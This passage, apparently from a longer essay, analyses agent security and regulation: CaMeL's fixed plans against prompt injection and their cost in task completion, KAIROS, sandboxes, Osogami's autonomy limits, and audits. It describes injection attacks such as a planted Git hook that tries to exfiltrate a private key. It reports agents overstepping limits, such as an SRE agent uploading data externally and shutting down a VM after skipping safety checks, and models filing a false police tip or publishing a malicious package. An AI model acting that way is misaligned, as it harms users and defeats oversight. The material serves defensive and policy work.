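A limit reduces an agent's usefulness more when legitimate work more often needs an action that the limit excludes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a well-known example of such a limit. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan separately for each request, before any model reads untrusted data.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

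1. A planning model reads the request but not the file. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the account number and amount, and sends the payment.
2. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the file and extracts the two values.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks it against security rules before passing it to a tool.

Hidden instructions in the bill cannot add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the bill. They might still cause the second model to extract the attacker's account number, which the security rules are meant to catch.

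In *KAIROS* (2026), Hempel, Loose and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 0.2%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 82.7% to 38.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL also stopped every attack and completed about 30% of tasks.

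These tests may overstate how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness when a person is present. Hempel and colleagues ran every defence without human help, so nobody could approve a legitimate action that CaMeL had blocked. The reduction also varied with the model. A fixed plan makes little difference when the agent can complete few tasks even without one. Llama 3.3, for example, completed only 29.8% of tasks without protection and 26.5% with CaMeL.

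### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Most AgentDojo tasks suit a fixed plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of the 97 require the agent to change its plan as it works, and introduced a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. For example, the agent might need to follow a legitimate instruction from an outside source, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The new tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

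With each of four models, CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed no tasks. Completing none was almost inevitable, because every task needs replanning, which CaMeL rules out. The result therefore shows a limit of the design rather than how much usefulness CaMeL typically loses.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed about 43 fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, but at most six of those needed a new plan. Most of the loss must have another cause, such as mistakes in the planner's programs or security rules that blocked legitimate actions.

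The table compares CaMeL with other defences. The tool filter is the closest to a fixed action list, because it selects the tools for each task before the agent starts. Progent uses a language model to write rules for each task and update them as the agent works. Hempel and colleagues' system, KAIROS, can postpone a decision about a doubtful action.

| Benchmark and model | Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
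|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | Tool filter | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | KAIROS | 1.7% | 51.7% |

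The tool filter did badly on AgentDyn because it removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but were essential later. *ActGov*, whose rules people reviewed in advance, lost much less usefulness on the same benchmark, so careful rules can avoid some of this loss.

A low attack success rate means little without the task completion rate. In *CT0* (2026), a guard based on fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks in a test on AgentDojo tasks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without the guard.

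### When the loss is worth accepting

Whether a developer should accept such a loss depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Let $a$ be the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, and let $L$ be the damage from one successful attack, measured in completed tasks. If attacks are rare, the AgentDojo results with GPT-4.1 imply that CaMeL is better than no protection when

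$$a \cdot L \cdot (0.470 - 0.002) > 0.827 - 0.380 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \cdot L > 0.96$$

If one task in 1,000 encounters an attack, a successful attack would have to cost about as much as 960 completed tasks are worth to justify a defence as restrictive as CaMeL. For a shop that saves $5 on each task, that is about $4,800. The $500 rule already keeps any single refund far below that, so the shop might not need such a defence. A bank whose agent could transfer $1 million would reach the opposite conclusion.

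The calculation assumes the rate of attacks stays the same. An attacker who finds a weakness in an unprotected agent will probably use it again, so the shop would also need its daily cap.

### Postponing a decision

Strict rules make agents less useful partly because the policy engine has to decide immediately, before the consequences of an action are clear. KAIROS can hold an action back while the agent continues working.

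In one example, a setup guide includes an instruction for a coding agent to install a script that Git will run whenever the agent commits a change. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so a rule against them would block useful work. KAIROS saves the script in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits a change, the script tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks the transfer, and a language model that reviews the evidence discards the script.

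Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused every action its policy could not approve. The agent completed 42.7% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 85.1% when KAIROS could postpone decisions, and attacks succeeded about equally often. Because both versions used the same policy, this is unusually direct evidence of how much default deny can reduce usefulness. About half of the tasks completed when decisions could be postponed depended on actions that the policy could not approve in advance.

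The disadvantage is a weaker guarantee. KAIROS guarantees that no action takes effect outside the agent's environment until the monitor releases it. But a language model decides whether to release doubtful actions, and that model reads text that an attacker may have written. When attackers adapted to the system, 8.8% of their attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an unprotected agent. The model cannot override a rule that forbids an action, so a developer can still set firm limits.

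The system can't postpone a decision about an action if the agent needs the result before it can continue, such as the reply to a web request. Usefulness also falls as delays accumulate. On AgentDyn, tasks kept about 90% of their usefulness when the agent had to work around one held action, and 62% when it had to work around two or more.

### How a boundary can increase autonomy

A firm boundary can also make an agent more useful, because people are willing to supervise an agent less when they know how much damage it can do. For example, the sandbox that Anthropic added to Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%. With fewer requests to answer, users might give each one more thought.

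The figure measures interruptions, not whether the agent completed more tasks or caused less harm. It also comes from a limit on resources, not on actions. A fixed list could have the same effect if it covered most of the work, but a list with many gaps would add interruptions.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning in publishing a container set-up that lets Claude Code run unattended. It argues that companies can use an agent much more widely if it can only read a database than if it can also change live data. But a boundary can be too tight for some work. The claude.ai container, for example, cannot reach the user's own files.

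After running Azure SRE Agent for a year, Microsoft's engineers similarly argue that if a person must approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system one click at a time. They also found that instructions were not enough to control the agent. When asked to interpret a screenshot, the agent uploaded it to a free online text-recognition service. Another time, it was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one.

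Microsoft responded by moving control out of the agent and into the runtime, the trusted software around it:

- **Code.** Each agent runs its code in its own small virtual machine, where it can install packages and start programs freely. The software that governs it runs elsewhere.
- **Network.** The runtime blocks outgoing connections unless a rule permits them, so the agent could try the text-recognition service again but would not reach it.
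- **Credentials.** The agent's tools receive a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with a real credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination.
- **Changes.** The agent may read data without asking. It needs a person's approval to change anything, and the runtime blocks deletions.

The last rule is close to a short fixed list. Microsoft considers it safe but too blunt, because it treats restarting a test machine like shutting down a critical one. The company is building a separate guard that scores each action by its type, target and supporting evidence, so that low-risk changes can proceed without approval. This would give the agent more freedom, but as a guardrail, the guard could misjudge a change.

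Microsoft has also found gaps in the boundary, including one case where the agent could carry out a blocked action by using a different tool. The boundary depends on how customers set it up. Microsoft's *Network integration*, an earlier page of the product's documentation, lists unrestricted network access as the default and recommends a private network for production use.

Mehta and Agarwal's account shows that the design is workable, but they don't report how many tasks the agent completes or how often it fails. Their account also bears on another claim by Yudkowsky and Soares, that developers will not confine AI because connected systems earn more money. Confining commercial agents can be profitable because it lets companies sell more autonomy. That incentive helps only where confinement makes the agent's work acceptably safe, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it can do so for superintelligent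 AI.

### How lists grow

A developer can recover lost usefulness by adding actions to the list. Users complain about missing actions but not about unnecessary ones, so the list tends to grow. Even if each addition is sensible, the list can end up permitting far more than the developer would have approved at the start. The agent is still guaranteed to take only listed actions in each run, but this guarantee rules out less as the list grows.

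A user tired of permission requests may choose "always allow" to stop them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that old "always allow" choices can override newer prohibitions. It also describes the drawback of a safer rule, under which permissions stored in a project take effect only once the user trusts the project's folder. Until then, a user who relied on those permissions has to approve each command or write new rules. Trusting the folder ends the interruptions but activates all its permissions at once.

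One-off approvals keep the list of permitted actions short. KAIROS releases only the action under review and holds the next one that relies on the same untrusted information. But these repeated delays make the agent less useful, which creates pressure to grant permanent permissions.

Developers can also test whether an entry is still necessary. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for permissions that a software project's rules request for coding agents. It compares the agent's work on a task with and without a permission, and checks the resulting program instead of trusting the agent's claim to have finished. If the task succeeds without the permission, the system flags the permission as suspicious. One such test doesn't justify removing an entry, because another task may need it. For example, the shop's agent might need an action only for the annual stocktake.

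### Allow-lists on ordinary computers

Organisations already use allow-lists to control which programs can run on their computers, a practice called application control. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, surveys government bodies about this every year. According to ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), 57% met at least its second-highest standard for application control in 2022–23, 36% in 2023–24 and 48% in 2024–25.

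Departments and certain other bodies have had to meet this standard since July 2022, while other bodies are only encouraged to. Of the 180 respondents to the latest survey, 101 were under this obligation. About 86 respondents (48%) complied, so at least 15 of the 101 had still not done so three years later.

The fall in 2023–24 followed a change in the standard. ASD had found that attackers were increasingly "living off the land", or misusing legitimate software already on a computer. It began to require Microsoft's list of applications to block and a yearly review of the application control rules. An allow-list now needed a deny-list as well, because some approved programs were too flexible to be safe. The shell causes the same problem on an agent's list of allowed actions.

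Outdated technology is another obstacle. In 2025, 59% of the bodies said it had made ASD's eight main security measures, which include application control, harder to carry out. They most often kept it because they lacked dedicated funding or a workable replacement.

These figures, which the organisations reported themselves, show how many met the standard. They don't measure how much work the lists blocked or how many attacks they stopped. They still suggest that a list is hard to maintain even when law or government policy requires it and the programs on it change slowly, and an agent's tools may change much faster.

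### Tasks that suit a fixed list

Short, repetitive tasks suit a fixed list best, because the cost of a missing action grows with the length of the task. Suppose a list includes each action an agent needs with probability $c$, independently of the others. The list then permits a whole task of $n$ actions with probability

$$c^n$$

If $c$ is 95%, the list permits about 86% of three-step tasks, 70% of seven-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks. Real tasks often repeat the same actions, so the decline may be less steep, but a list that seems nearly complete can still block most long tasks.

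It also helps if a person can easily take over when the agent is refused an action. If 5% of the shop's 1,000 daily refund requests are for $500 or more, the staff have to handle 50 and the agent can handle the other 950. Filing expense claims, sending password-reset links and booking from a list of approved flights are similar. In all of these tasks, a developer can name nearly every action in advance, limit its arguments and check the result.

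Coding and fault investigation rarely meet these conditions, because each step depends on what the agent has just found. Developers can still let the agent work freely in a sandbox and apply a fixed list only to its actions outside the sandbox. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to run any command on a copy of a project, but outside it only to submit a change for review. This arrangement depends on a reviewer who can understand the change, but someone reviewing research by a far more capable model is in Alice's position.

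## What regulators and auditors could ask for

A regulator can seldom watch a company's agent at work, but it could require the company to keep a log, restrict what the agent may do, or prove that the restriction holds. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes an approach based on restriction.

### Osogami's proposal

Before putting an agent into use, its developer or deployer would submit three things to a regulator:

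- **Action space.** A description of the actions the agent may take without a person.
- **Autonomy limit.** The largest number of actions it may take in a row before a person steps in, with an explanation of how the developer counts them.
- **Safety evidence.** Past performance and test results showing that shorter sequences of actions were safe.

The regulator would review the agent's action list and its limit on the number of actions, then decide whether to allow the agent. Each type of agent would have its own list and limit, so those for an agent that controls physical devices would differ from those for an agent that mainly writes text. The limit could apply only to actions that affect the outside world, such as tool calls, and not to the model's internal reasoning. An agent that reaches its limit before finishing its task could consult a person and continue under supervision.

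Existing rules often rely on how much computation went into training a model. Osogami argues that these rules miss agents that become more able by reasoning for longer while in use. Computation during use is also hard to count, because agents can run in parallel, reuse stored results and keep learning. He also doesn't want rules about dangerous states of the world, since nobody can list or observe every condition that might precede a catastrophe. But people write the list of actions, and software can count the actions on it.

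He considers an agent unfit for use if its actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. Read strictly, this would exclude any coding agent with an unrestricted shell.

Anthropic's hacking incidents give the autonomy limit some support. A limit of 1,000 actions would have brought in a person before Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package and before Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company.

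### From T − 1 actions to T

Osogami's simplest rule for setting the limit lets an agent take up to $T$ actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of $T-1$ actions carries very low risk. A sequence of $T$ actions then counts as low risk.

This resembles proof by induction, except that very low risk at one length implies only low risk at the next, so the developer needs new evidence before adding another action. If each round of evidence took a week, a developer who started at ten actions would need 990 weeks, or about 19 years, to reach 1,000. Osogami acknowledges that his rule would slow the growth of autonomy and says this is intentional.

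The evidence is also hard to get. Even a short list of actions allows trillions of ten-step sequences, and a developer can test only a tiny share of them. In practice, the evidence would show that the sequences agents happened to take were harmless, but it could not rule out harm from the others.

Osogami justifies the step with an assumption about how quickly risk can change. Let $g(z)$ measure the risk of a sequence $z$, with $g(z) \le 0$ meaning acceptable, and let $d$ be the distance between two sequences. He assumes that

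$$|g(z) - g(z')| \le d(z, z')$$

so similar sequences have similar risks. In his simplest version, the distance is the difference in length. But two sequences of the same length are then at distance zero, and the formula makes their risks equal. Ten order look-ups would be exactly as risky as reading a customer's file, emailing it to a stranger and doing eight look-ups. Osogami himself writes that length is not a direct measure of risk. A finer measure of distance could separate the two sequences, but evidence about one sequence would then cover fewer others.

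The example of the file and the email also shows that the reasoning is circular. Each action looks harmless by itself, so the rule seems to allow the pair. Osogami rules this out by also assuming that the shorter sequence leaves the world in a state from which any single action is safe. Reading the file violates that assumption if the agent can send email. But to find this out, the developer has to work out what each possible next action would do, which is the question the step was meant to settle. For a short list of actions with known effects, a reachability search answers that question directly.

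Osogami relies on empirical studies to confirm his assumptions and offers the scheme as a baseline for further research. The scheme is a reasonable way to decide how cautiously to extend an agent's freedom, but it does not prove that the next action is safe.

### Harmless actions and chance encounters

The proposal also assumes that each action is harmless on its own in normal conditions. Osogami's examples include writing a document, searching the web and using an external tool. He is concerned with human extinction, and the assumption is plausible for harm on that scale if the tools are ordinary. It fails for smaller harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder by submitting a single form.

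Specifying "normal conditions" is also difficult because the same action can be safe in one starting state and harmful in another. Restarting a server is usually harmless, but not when every other server is down. Osogami leaves the starting state out of his rule because an agent can observe so little of it. He suggests that the starting state's influence often fades with time, but concedes that the mathematical condition for this rarely holds in the real world.

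For agents that work together, he would limit the size of a graph containing all their actions. A central controller could keep count, and agents without one would have to report their actions to one another. Without a shared count, 1,000 agents with a limit of 100 actions each could take 100,000 actions before anybody stepped in.

He has no solution for agents that interact by chance. Suppose the shop's pricing agent cuts the price of lamps whenever stock is high, and the supplier's agent ships more lamps whenever sales rise. Together they could fill the warehouse with lamps that the shop sells at a loss. Each agent might stay within its own limit, and a regulator that reviewed the two submissions separately would find nothing wrong with either.

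Osogami suggests building a limit on the number of actions into an agent's objective, so that the agent counts its own actions and shuts down when it reaches the limit. The limit would then depend on the model. If a policy engine kept the count instead, it could guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. The person who reviews each sequence of actions would still matter. With a limit of 100 actions, for example, approval fatigue could lead that person to click through carelessly after every hundred.

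### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements for deployed systems to those it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, avoiding trusting it too readily, overriding its output and stopping it. A company could meet both articles with a good log, trained staff and a stop button. Neither requires a fixed list of actions or a proof.

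These duties are not yet in force. An amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education, migration and access to essential services, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants would.

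Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes much closer to what the critics want. It includes least privilege and a control called "allow-by-exception", which applies default deny to software and requires the organisation to review its list of approved programs regularly. It also includes Anderson's reference monitor, with his three conditions, but NIST leaves this out of the standard sets it recommends for ordinary systems. Federal agencies must follow the catalogue, but it is voluntary for most companies.

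An allow-by-exception list names programs, so it has the same weakness described earlier for shells. NIST has begun to adapt its controls to agents. In August 2025 it proposed separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents, including how to limit and monitor their access.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's law requires such audits.

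The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. It gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Its report must assess the developer's internal controls and state whether the developer substantially complied. The public gets a redacted copy.

But the developer writes the framework, and going without fixed action lists is a violation only if the framework commits the developer to them. In that case, the auditor can check whether the developer kept to the lists, and a materially false statement about compliance would break the law. Osogami's objection to training compute also applies, because the threshold ignores computation during use. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model is not covered by the duty.

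| Rule | Logs | Restriction | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | People must be able to override and stop the system | No |
| NIST least privilege and allow-by-exception | Other controls in the catalogue cover logs | Yes, on access and on software | No |
| NIST reference monitor | No | Yes, on every access | Close to it, through complete analysis and testing |
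| Illinois audit law | Incident reports within 72 hours | Only what the developer's framework sets | Evidence of compliance, not of safety |

Illinois's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has happened, so a developer that doesn't read its logs may have nothing to report. An escape that injured nobody would count as a critical incident only if it led to catastrophic harm, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

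### Safety cases

None of these rules requires a company to argue that its agent is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. The shop might claim that its refund agent cannot cost it more than $5,000 a day in refunds. That claim would depend on three others: every refund goes through the refund tool, the tool never lets the day's total exceed the $5,000 cap, and the agent cannot change the cap. Network tests and payment records could support the first, a proof could support the second, and the shop's account settings could support the third. Somebody would still have to decide whether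 losing $5,000 a day is acceptable.

The format makes weak points easier to find, because a critic can attack one claim at a time. It also allows a case to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a proof about a policy engine and an error rate for a guardrail, as long as the case does not present the error rate as a guarantee.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

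The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what such a case would cover:

- **Alignment training.** Developers would clean training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating. They would also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which a run must stop.
- **Containment.** They would use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, along with every service the model could touch during training.
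- **Monitoring.** A live monitor would alert someone on call and pause a run automatically before it caused harm. Transcripts would go into storage that nobody can alter.

The containment measures respond directly to the July breach, in which a package service was the way out. But the evidence they produce comes mostly from tests, and a finished model may find a flaw that its earlier versions missed.

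The proposal covers only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI also described a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project's cooperation.

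OpenAI still writes its own cases and is their main judge. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure that the September plan would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would put the industry far ahead of where it was. The same post reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. In a later proposal, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold, but they didn't say who would enforce this. OpenAI favours a threshold based partly on how well a model predicts text. It has published such scores for its own models, but they come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

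### What an auditor could check

An auditor can examine a fixed action set without evaluating the model. The table lists what the auditor could verify about the shop's refund agent and what they would have to take on trust.

| Question | What the auditor can verify | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| What is on the list? | The list in use names every permitted action, and the engine refuses anything else | Each action is acceptable in all the conditions the agent will meet |
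| What do the rules on arguments permit? | Logical analysis finds no permitted call that breaks a stated limit | The limits are the right ones, and customers' claims are true |
| Is there another route? | Connections from inside the sandbox fail, and every payment matches an approval | The kernel, the cloud provider and permitted services have no undiscovered flaw |
| Who can change the list? | The agent's credentials cannot edit it, and a record names everyone who has | Administrators use their access honestly |
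| Does the engine refuse? | It blocks forbidden calls, and no call gets through when the engine is down | It treats untested calls the same way, unless a proof covers them |

The auditor should send the test calls straight to the gateway instead of asking the agent to misbehave, because a refusal by the model doesn't show that the gate works. A script could request refunds of $499.99, $500, minus $200 and "not a number", then request a valid amount as an unauthorized caller. It could also send two refunds at once when only one fits under the daily cap. The auditor should then switch the engine off, because some gates and sandboxes fail open and a test of normal operation would not reveal it.

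The hardest item to establish is that no other route exists. Auditors could, for example, compare the engine's approvals with the payment provider's records. If the provider paid 9,812 refunds in a month and the engine approved 9,810, two refunds took another route or some of the records are wrong. If the records match, nobody used another route that month, but one may still exist.

Audits also go out of date. The shop might add a tool the week after the audit, or the warehouse might change how its software responds to a note. To catch some of these changes, an auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the rules and the engine's code, then check at random times that the running version still matches. This check would not detect changes to the warehouse's software. For systems outside the shop's control, the auditor could at most list the ones the agent can influence and note that nobody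 has verified how they respond.

If a developer promised a fixed action set in its framework, the Illinois law would give an auditor enough access for most of these checks. Yearly visits would be too infrequent for an agent whose tools change every month.

### Mandated lists or duties about outcomes

A regulator could require every agent to have a fixed action list, or it could require developers to prevent certain harms and let them choose how.

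The best argument for mandated lists is that an inspector can find a violation before it causes harm. If an agent can reach the payment system without passing the policy engine, the company is in breach whether or not any money has gone missing. Early detection matters most when the company could not pay for or undo the damage. A fine on a company worth $10 million does little for the victims of a $1 billion loss. The duty also stays the same whichever model the agent uses, so the regulator does not have to predict what the next model will be able to do.

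Supporters of outcome-based duties can answer that a company could easily comply with a list mandate without making anything safer, for example by submitting a list with one entry, "run a shell command". To prevent that, the regulator would have to specify how narrow each entry must be, for products it doesn't know and tools that change. Europe's experience suggests that writing such detail can be slow. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason the AI Act was harder to comply with than expected. Strict lists can also stop legitimate work, as CaMeL's fixed plans did.

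The same law contains an outcome-based duty. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from 2 December 2026 it prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material without reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Suggested measures include refusal training, filters and limits on use, but none is mandatory, so a company can choose whatever works best for its product. The drawback is that people can disagree about what counts as "sufficiently", and the evidence will usually be test results, with all their limits.

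OpenAI has asked for a different trigger in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which calls for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States based on models' capabilities. That would direct attention to the models most able to cause a catastrophe. But it could miss dangerous deployments of less capable models, because an old model with unlimited access to the payment system could empty the shop's account as thoroughly as a new one.

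Mandated lists make most sense for actions that are easy to name and hard to reverse, such as paying money, deleting records and granting access. A regulator could require software outside the model to restrict those actions and their arguments, and have auditors test that software as described above. For coding inside a sandbox or open-ended research, where nobody can write a useful list in advance, a regulator would do better to set requirements for outcomes and ask for a safety case showing they are met. Osogami's three documents would help in both situations. His step from $T-1$ to $T$ proves little, but a regulator with those documents would at least know what an agent may do and how long it may act alone.
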